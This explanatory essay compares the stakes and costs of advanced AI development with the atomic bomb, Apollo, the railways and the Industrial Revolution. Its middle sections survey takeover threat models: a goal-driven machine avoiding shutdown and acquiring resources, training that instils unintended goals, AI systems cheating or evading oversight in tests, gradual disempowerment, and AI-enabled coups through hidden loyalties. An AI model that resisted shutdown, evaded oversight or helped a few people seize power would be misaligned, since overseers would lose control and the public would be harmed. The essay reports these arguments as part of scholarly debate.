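# How high are the stakes of advanced AI development compared with earlier historic projects?

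## The claim and what "stakes" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the intellectual work of people. Some of its leaders rank it above everything humanity has undertaken before. In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that successfully moving to a world with superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond human ability) is "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on American television the same year that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity". Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, traced the comparison to a 2018 Google town hall, where Pichai added that fire "kills people, too" and that people had to overcome its downsides before they could harness it.

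Critics of the companies often agree with them about the scale of the stakes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that in response, less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the world that AI's own developers ranked the threat with nuclear war.

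Checking such claims requires first establishing what kind of AI they concern, what "stakes" means, and which earlier projects belong in the comparison.

### The kinds of AI in question

One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, but the required level of ability varies considerably between definitions. OpenAI's essay describes systems "generally smarter than humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and measures AI against it with test batteries that psychologists devised for people. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require only the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists further variants, including a machine that can do most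 human professions at least as well as a typical human. A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so people who agree on what it can do may still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the basic reason to expect so much of such a machine: every invention and theory so far has had to pass through a human brain.

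Other terms describe effects without specifying the machine's abilities. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a much stronger condition. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research that has used the term since 2016, found that most people who encountered it underestimated how large a change it meant. To correct this, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Such charts mainly show lasting change, so a catastrophe from which the survivors recover has little visible effect on them, however many people it kills.

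*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) sorts past technologies into three levels. Nuclear weapons, which transformed one domain, are on the lowest level, electricity is on the middle level, and only the agricultural and industrial revolutions are on the highest. Pichai's remark is therefore a weaker claim than it seems, because AI could matter more than electricity and still matter less than the Industrial Revolution. AI could also reach any of the three levels without being AGI, since a collection of narrower systems might be enough.

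As of December 2026, AI can do some things that no person has managed, but it still fails at fairly ordinary tasks. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. AI agents have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own working week, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The writer Ethan Mollick calls one of those models "jagged AGI", as quoted in *Fable 5.2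 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Five meanings of "high stakes"

The stakes of an undertaking are how much better its good outcomes would be than its bad ones, and how likely each outcome is. People call stakes "high" for at least five reasons, and an undertaking can have high stakes for one of these reasons but not the others.

The most obvious part of the stakes is the size of the outcomes. Nuclear weapons changed war between great powers about as drastically as any invention could, although most of daily life went on as before. The stakes also depend on reach, meaning how many people an outcome affects. Electricity changed lighting, communication, medicine and trade for almost everyone who received it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat size and reach as separate dimensions, which they call "extremity" and "breadth", but grant that the two usually increase together.

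The stakes also depend on probability, which is easier to overlook. The 1969 Moon landing had a real chance of failing, but the worst outcome would have been the loss of three astronauts and some American prestige. A nuclear war is far less likely in any given year but would be far worse. The usual way to compare such cases is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than most estimates of the Second World War's death toll. The result is only as reliable as the probability estimate, however. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected loss drops to eight million, and nobody can easily tell 1% from 0.1% for events without precedent.

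OpenAI's essay describes the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside". Taken literally, this leaves nothing to calculate, because a boundless quantity multiplied by any probability above zero is still boundless.

The stakes also depend on whether anyone can undo the result. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available. The QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878, comes close to meeting that condition, but few people worry about it. Permanence raises the stakes when the change is large. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such an outcome would be enormous, affect everyone and be irreversible.

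Finally, speed matters because it affects how well people can respond. Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that writing spread over centuries, and that printing took decades both to spread and to come under effective rules. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread faster than electricity did because it runs on existing information technology. Employers would then have less time to find new uses for the workers it displaces. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformations is more likely than a single one if progress keeps accelerating. Institutions could then still be adjusting to one transformation when the next arrives.

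### The stakes of a technology and the stakes of a decision

The stakes of a decision are the difference it makes compared with what would happen otherwise, so a decision about a technology can have small stakes even when the technology itself has enormous ones. If a company gives up building a powerful system and a rival finishes the same system six months later, the company's choice has changed the date, the owner, and perhaps the care that went into the work, but not whether the system exists.

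OpenAI's position rests on this distinction. It holds that stopping AGI forever is not "possible or desirable", which leaves the questions of who develops it, when and how. Those can be large questions too. The company prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one, and it warns that an autocratic government with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that there is no safe baseline, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether and when to have, and he rejects critics' comparison to Russian roulette. His simple model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old,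 which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life after the launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years whenever *x* is below roughly 97%.

This startling number depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put the limit at about 33%. The model also compares developing superintelligence now with never developing it, although the realistic alternative is to develop it later. In Bostrom's fuller versions, the danger falls as safety research advances, and some delay is usually best when the initial risk is substantial, typically years rather than decades. The calculation also counts only people alive today. Bostrom accepts that existential risk becomes a central concern for anyone who also counts future generations. The mathematician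 Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Whatever the outcome of this dispute, the dangers of a technology have to be weighed against the dangers of going without it or waiting for it.

How much of this applies depends on whether advanced AI would arrive anyway. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) grants that this view helps chart likely paths for AI but objects that it understates how much institutions and interests shape what gets built. Fisher and Severini also point out that people who believe AGI is inevitable have a reason to get there first, and their race then makes the belief look correct. A company that cites inevitability is itself helping to make AGI look inevitable.

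People may also have less time to choose than the effects take to appear. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened. If AI follows that pattern, the highest-stakes decisions could come years before a large effect appears in the statistics.

### Three kinds of "earlier project"

OpenAI calls the move to superintelligence a project, and Pichai compares AI to fire and electricity. A project is a different sort of thing from fire or electricity, and people who talk about "earlier historic projects" tend to mix up at least three such sorts.

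The atomic bomb and the Apollo program were bounded projects. Each had one government behind it, one goal, and a moment when everyone could see whether it had worked. AI development has several competing companies and no agreed end point; OpenAI expects the first AGI to be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". The railways were an infrastructure boom, in which many investors paid for a network before they knew what traffic it would carry. Some lost their money, but the track stayed in use. The Industrial Revolution was a long, unplanned transition with no budget or deadline, and no single body could have cancelled it.

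How high the stakes of AI look depends on which earlier project it is compared with. AI seems to matter more than Apollo on almost any view of its future, because even a technology on the scale of the internet affects more lives than a Moon landing. The atomic bomb is a harder comparison because it created a lasting danger to civilization, and AI would have to carry a comparable risk of catastrophe to match it. The comparison with the railways naturally raises questions about money, such as whether the spending will pay for itself and what will remain if it does not. On that comparison, a person could reasonably conclude that the stakes are much the same as last time. The Industrial Revolution is the hardest to match, because AI would have to permanently change the material conditions of life for most of humanity.

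Makrehchi makes similar comparisons and gets a different answer from each. If AI is like nuclear technology, its risks are irreversible and possibly catastrophic, and software spreads more easily than fissile material. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring long-run growth after a painful adjustment. If it is the latest wave of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, it looks fairly familiar. Makrehchi takes some comfort from the record, in which societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval into new institutions. But that comfort is limited, because the record can only include upheavals that people survived to write about.

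AI may not fit neatly into any of the three groups. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that no single technology clearly caused the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have needed a cluster of technologies and favorable social conditions. They add that AI is arguably more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology. If so, corporate projects financed like a railway boom could set off a transition that none of the companies planned.

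### Three readings of the claim

Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, from "skeptics", who do not. Transformationalists include both optimists and alarmists, who disagree about whether the change will be good.

On the optimistic reading, advanced AI would speed up science enough to cure diseases, slow or reverse aging and make people much richer. It could also help humanity avoid wars and engineered plagues, so going without it would be a grave loss.

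The alarmed view is that people do not know how to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals they intend, and that a failure could be final. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that disaster is close to certain and calls for a global ban. Others think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

Skeptics expect AI's effects to be profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and to come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sum up this view in the phrase "normal technology".

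## The theoretical argument, premise by premise

People who expect AI to remake society, whether they welcome that or dread it, mostly rely on an argument that predates chatbots. It has four premises. First, AI can come to exceed human ability across the board. Second, systems that capable could take control of events, be given control by people who find that convenient, or give control to a small group. Third, the result could be permanent. Fourth, permanent outcomes matter more than temporary ones. Anyone who accepts all four should rank advanced AI above almost every earlier project, because almost none of those projects could have permanently settled humanity's future.

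The first three premises are only about what could happen, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree widely about how likely they are to come true together. Suppose one person gives each premise an 80% chance of coming true, assuming that the ones before it have. The chance that all three come true is then about 51%. For someone who gives each premise 30%, it is below 3%, lower by a factor of almost 20.

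### Can AI exceed human ability across the board?

The classic argument comes from the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful and opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

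Bostrom later expressed the idea as a fraction, in which the speed at which AI improves equals the design effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If AI does the design work itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential as long as each further improvement stays equally difficult. If improvements get easier, growth is faster than exponential and can in theory reach infinity in a finite time. If they get harder, growth is slower than exponential, and it becomes linear when difficulty rises as fast as intelligence. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

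The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has justified growth assumptions of this kind. He points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) that many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. A 1960 model predicted that the world population would become infinite by 2026, but it was about eight billion when that year began.

Good ideas also tend to get harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but its research productivity fell 18-fold, so it had to keep adding money and people. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

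Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which take time to build. The smallest transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, which limits how much smaller they can get.

Thorstad's last objection is that computing power has grown much faster than what computers achieve with it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

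These objections are strongest against the claim that AI will suddenly become thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and the first premise requires only somewhat more than that. A system slightly better than the best experts in every field, running day and night in a million copies, would exceed human ability without being a thousand times more intelligent than anyone. AI could also surpass people one field at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 and scored close to random guessing on hard science questions in early 2023. Two years later they outscored people with doctorates on such questions.

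The gradual version of the first premise is therefore fairly secure, but the explosive version is much less so. The difference affects the stakes, because a slower rise would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### Could AI take control?

A highly capable machine is not necessarily dangerous. The usual reason to think it might be is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would calculate fewer if someone switched it off and more if it obtained extra data centers. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and seek more data centers, even without any hostility toward people. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or win at chess. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any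 level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and so implies that greater intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book calling for a global ban, add an account of how a machine could acquire the wrong goals. Developers do not program an AI system's goals directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. They compare this to evolution, which favored people who ate energy-rich food but produced a species that invented calorie-free sweeteners. If a weak system learns the wrong goals, developers can find the problem and train it again. If the system is stronger than its developers, they might discover the problem only when they can no longer fix it. Current AI systems sometimes cheat or evade oversight in tests, which is evidence that training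 can fail to produce what developers intended, but not that such a failure would be fatal.

Critics have long complained that this reasoning is too abstract. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose views appear in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, objects that most of the classic arguments depend on fuzzy concepts such as "general intelligence" or "goals" and on toy thought experiments. The pi machine is one such thought experiment. Someone who wants a cup of coffee also has a reason to own the café, but almost nobody buys a café for that reason, because coffee is cheap and buying a café is a nuisance. Instrumental convergence shows that many goals give *some* reason to seek power. A takeover would also require goals so open-ended that more power always helps, and other considerations too weak to restrain the system.

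Defenders can reply that developers are moving toward these conditions on purpose, because customers will pay more for systems that pursue long, open-ended tasks with little supervision than for systems that stop and ask. This makes the worry reasonable, but it doesn't support the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Their conclusion requires the training failure to be close to unavoidable and the first serious failure to be unrecoverable.

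### Could people hand control over?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI through a long series of sensible-looking decisions, even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never plot to seize power.

They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They think voting and shopping are part of the answer, but the larger part is that these systems cannot run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to labor. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A system that depends on people this heavily has to keep them fed, educated and reasonably cooperative, and even brutal regimes have tended to collapse when they failed at this.

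If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes the next round of replacement easier. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, so people who have lost economic influence lose political influence too.

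Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent either outcome, because every owner would still face the same competition.

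The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that society would be so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that this scenario includes only feedbacks that make things worse. People who are losing their livelihoods and status usually organize, strike and vote, and sometimes they riot. They can also act before the loss arrives, much as depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Such expectations could cause an upheaval that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from this upheaval and not only from the technology itself.

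This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default, but it is weaker as reassurance, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, when people still hold nearly all the leverage, but the harm may then be too small or distant to provoke much resistance.

### Could AI hand control to a few people?

The danger might also come from people whose AI does exactly what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this could happen. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from thousands of people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. AI that can replace those people removes the need for their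 consent.

Davidson and colleagues single out three warning signs. The head of a government or company might openly deploy AI that is loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a system that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people might have sole access to the systems best at planning, weapons design, persuasion or hacking. They propose fairly ordinary remedies: rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems.

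That ordinariness supports the most general reply to all three routes, which is that goals, deployment and safeguards remain human choices. Jedlička, borrowing an image from a history of military technology, compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and argues that people should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead.

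The reply does show that none of these outcomes is inevitable, but how reassuring that is depends on who makes the choice. One careless developer might be enough for an AI takeover, even if many others are careful. In gradual disempowerment, millions of buyers and managers each make a small choice, so one person's refusal changes almost nothing. In a coup, the choice belongs to the people who would be seizing power.

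### Could the result be permanent?

Extinction is plainly permanent. It is less obvious that lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse, would be permanent, because every regime that tried to last forever has failed or is still young.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for this premise in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They start from the fact that digital information, unlike a person, need not change with age. A ruling institution could keep many copies of the AI systems that run it, compare them regularly, and restore any that had drifted. It could also keep the original versions and consult them about what the founders meant. If such an institution controlled the whole world and had no serious outside rival, little could dislodge it. They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible to pursue almost any fixed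 set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asks why lock-in has never happened. He answers that rulers die, new generations bring new values, governments cannot monitor everything, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Most modern governments also want to improve things rather than freeze them. Sufficiently advanced technology could weaken every one of these sources of change. Karnofsky imagines a society of "digital people", conscious minds that run as software, inside a virtual world that resets itself whenever something important changes.

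Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with total control at home can still lose a war. Karnofsky considers this the best reason to doubt lock-in, but he suggests several ways it might not apply, all of which he acknowledges are guesswork. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. Rival powers could divide up territory and agree never to attack each other. Settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to conquer.

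If lock-in is permanent, even a small chance of it in each century adds up. Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in, and a locked society never reopens. After 500 centuries, the chance that the society is still open is below 1%. This result depends on the assumption that locked societies never reopen. If they also have a 1% chance of reopening each century, neither condition is permanent, and the world tends toward spending half its time in each. Finnveden and colleagues show how the chance of reopening might get very close to zero, but not that anyone would build a system that achieves this, or that it would work the first time.

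An oppressive world government that lasted 500 years, rather than a million, would still raise the stakes, because it would do more harm than almost anything in recorded history. But the next step of the argument, which treats permanent outcomes as a separate category, would fail in that case.

### Do permanent outcomes outweigh temporary ones?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this in 1984 by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time, whereas extinction would prevent this.

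Suppose some safety measure cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. About eight billion people are alive today, so the measure would save eight million of them in expectation, not counting their descendants. That is a very large benefit, and it requires no unusual views about ethics.

The total is far larger if future people are included. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Even with only a billion people per century, a tenth of the present level, that leaves room for 10,000 trillion more people, according to *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). The same 0.1 percentage points then amounts to ten trillion lives. If humanity settled one in every thousand stars in our galaxy, the number of future people would rise to a trillion trillion. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup>. At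 that scale, the eight million present-day lives from the start of the calculation barely affect the total.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom used numbers like these to argue that someone who wants to maximize total well-being should care more about preventing extinction than about settling the universe quickly. Each second of delay in settling the reachable universe loses the potential for at least 100 trillion lives, but that is a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, and extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only people alive now, the best delay is usually a matter of years, so the recommended delay depends heavily on who is counted.

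Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) applies this reasoning to the present century. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and attributed almost two-thirds of it to superintelligence that does not share human aims. These figures are one philosopher's considered judgments, not measurements, but they are large enough that the argument does not have to rest on very small probabilities.

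Many people reject the step from eight million to ten trillion. On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists is not worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, so only the eight million count. Parfit raised a difficulty for this view. A policy that wrecks the climate over two centuries also changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. The people who inherit the damage would not have existed without the policy, so it is hard to name anyone it made worse off, yet most people think it wrong. A philosopher can agree that the policy is wrong and still deny that extra happy lives are worth creating for their own sake, so the dispute remains open.

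In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter, but disputes the calculation. The common errors he identifies are treating a cut in this century's risk as if it lowered the risk for all time, ignoring the other dangers that would remain, and assuming that the population will be as large as possible.

The first two errors make an enormous difference. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in this century and every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about six more, counting the one in which it goes extinct. With a billion people in each, that is six billion future people instead of 10,000 trillion. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points would save six million of them, fewer than the eight million it would save among people alive today. If the risk stays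 high, there is much less future to protect, even though high risk seems to make safety work more urgent.

Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* acknowledges that these corrections matter much less if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Thorstad's critics reply that nobody can rule this out. If there is even a 1% chance that risk soon falls to almost nothing and humanity lasts the full billion years, reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 100 billion or so future lives. The estimate therefore ranges from six million to ten trillion lives depending on a guess about how dangerous the distant future will be, and today's evidence can do little to settle that.

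A method that lets a 1% guess outweigh everything else is also suspicious. If any probability above zero counts, someone should hand their savings to a stranger who promises a large enough reward in another universe. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every alternative is uncomfortable too. A theory must either favor tiny chances of huge gains, sometimes give up a huge gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or abandon the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. MacAskill, who is sympathetic to concern for the distant future, concedes that philosophers have no good theory of such cases.

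This worry applies more to a donor who cites the 10<sup>52</sup> people who might follow to justify a gift that might cut the risk by one in a billion than to a government that faces a one-in-ten chance of extinction. If all of Ord's AI risk were extinction risk, the expected loss among people now alive would be roughly 800 million lives. The fourth premise adds a great deal to the stakes for people who accept it, but the stakes are already high without it if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate.

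### Is this the most important century?

If all four premises are true, the people alive now hold an extraordinary position in history. Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". Karnofsky made the fullest case that AI is the reason, in *The "most important century" blog post series*, on Cold Takes. Advanced technology could eventually lead to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. That civilization might be wonderful or terrible. AI that automates research could bring it about within decades instead of millennia, and Karnofsky thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive this century. The people alive today may therefore have a chance to shape everything that follows, but he thinks they are not ready for it.

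Karnofsky replies to people who find this absurd that the alternatives are strange too. Even if humanity does not start to settle the galaxy for another 100,000 years, people alive today are still among the very first who will ever live. The present period of economic growth is also brief and unusual, because growth must eventually slow. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

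MacAskill nevertheless doubts the conclusion. He defines an influential time as one in which a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, can do an unusual amount of good. This definition is meant to help altruists decide whether to spend now or invest. Money invested at 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist should spend now only if the present offers opportunities that later generations will not have.

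MacAskill's main objection is that the claim that we live at the hinge of history starts with a very low probability. Without further information, a person should assume that they are no more special than anyone else. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as drawing three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would require evidence that favors the claim by a factor of ten million. A typical successful medical trial favors its hypothesis by a factor of about three, and the case for a hinge of history consists of informal arguments about the future. MacAskill thinks those arguments are more likely to contain an error than to be right, especially as people tend to overrate their own times.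 In ancient China, for example, the statesman Li Si called his time "the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged his king to conquer the neighboring states.

He also argues from experience. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, didn't know about most of the dangers that threaten humanity, and considered slavery natural. That person would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. People in later centuries will probably see us in much the same way.

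In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) finds a flaw in the argument about starting probabilities. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy, but Parfit called this time a hinge because humanity might not survive it. Once extinction is possible, the correct starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over all possible values of *N*, where *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions. This is very different from 1 divided by the average *N*. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 on its own, or about one in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

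Raising the probability from one in 77,000 to one in ten would take evidence that favors the claim by a factor of about 8,500. That is a lot to ask of informal arguments, but far less than a factor of ten million.

Mogensen is also unconvinced by the comparison with 1600. Earlier people can shape everyone who comes after them, so calling them less influential is odd. The comparison works only because MacAskill leaves out the good that people do by investing, which includes persuading others to become altruists. Mogensen finds no clear line between investing in this sense and simply trying to improve the distant future.

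MacAskill accepts that some evidence counts against his objection, and considers rapid technological progress the strongest. A society that invents things quickly is more likely to come across the few inventions that decide its future. In 2025 he and Moorhouse wrote that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession". If they are right, the present, or a time very close to it, fits MacAskill's description of an influential period better than it did when he first raised the objection.

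Most of this dispute is about how the present compares with the future, which matters to someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it. Comparing AI development with earlier projects only requires comparing the present with the past, and the two sides disagree much less about that. MacAskill believes that people today have more influence over the long run than people at any earlier time. Karnofsky thinks that most of the case would hold even if lock-in were impossible, because this could still be humans' last chance to shape the transition to a world they no longer run.

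## What AI development costs beside earlier large projects

The dispute over permanent outcomes depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, but costs are easier to check. Total cost, adjusted for inflation, measures the resources a project used. A year's spending divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced, measures the burden on the economy that paid for it. Both are useful because the US economy is now about ten times as large as in 1945, so a sum that strained it then would be a much smaller burden today.

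### The atomic bomb and the Moon landings

The standard figures come from a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost $22 billion over five years, and Apollo cost $98 billion over 14 years. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the totals would be about $33 billion and $147 billion today. In its most expensive year, each project cost 0.4% of US GDP.

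A widely copied table puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of US GDP. That figure is too high, apparently because it divides the cost of the whole project by a single year's output. The project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time ($2.2 billion by the Congressional Research Service's count), which is 0.9% or slightly more of the roughly $225 billion the US economy produced in 1945. But the project ran for five years, in which the country produced a little over $1 trillion, so its average share was about 0.2%.

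The same mistake would put Apollo at 2.4% of GDP and the AI spending one economist projects for 2025 to 2032 at about a third of GDP. A share of GDP means little unless the reader knows what period it covers and whether it is a peak or an average.

### The railways

Private investors have spent far more, as a share of GDP, than either state project did. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed estimates that American railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5%. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the peak ended after railway companies had raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, and many had laid duplicate lines or built through thinly populated states. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of 350 companies were paying dividends.

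The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second railway across the continent. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and he began to cover the shortfall with his depositors' money. His bank failed that September, and within two years a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Construction later resumed, and Ahamed credits the railways with driving American growth for half a century.

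### The projection for AI

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in US AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032. That averages 3.63% of GDP a year, about nine times the Apollo program's share in its peak year.

The calculation starts with the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. Cooling and other overheads use 0.2 of every 1.2 watts the campus draws, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing. A current rack of Nvidia chips uses roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings the computing total to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power supply $0.4 billion, so the whole campus costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

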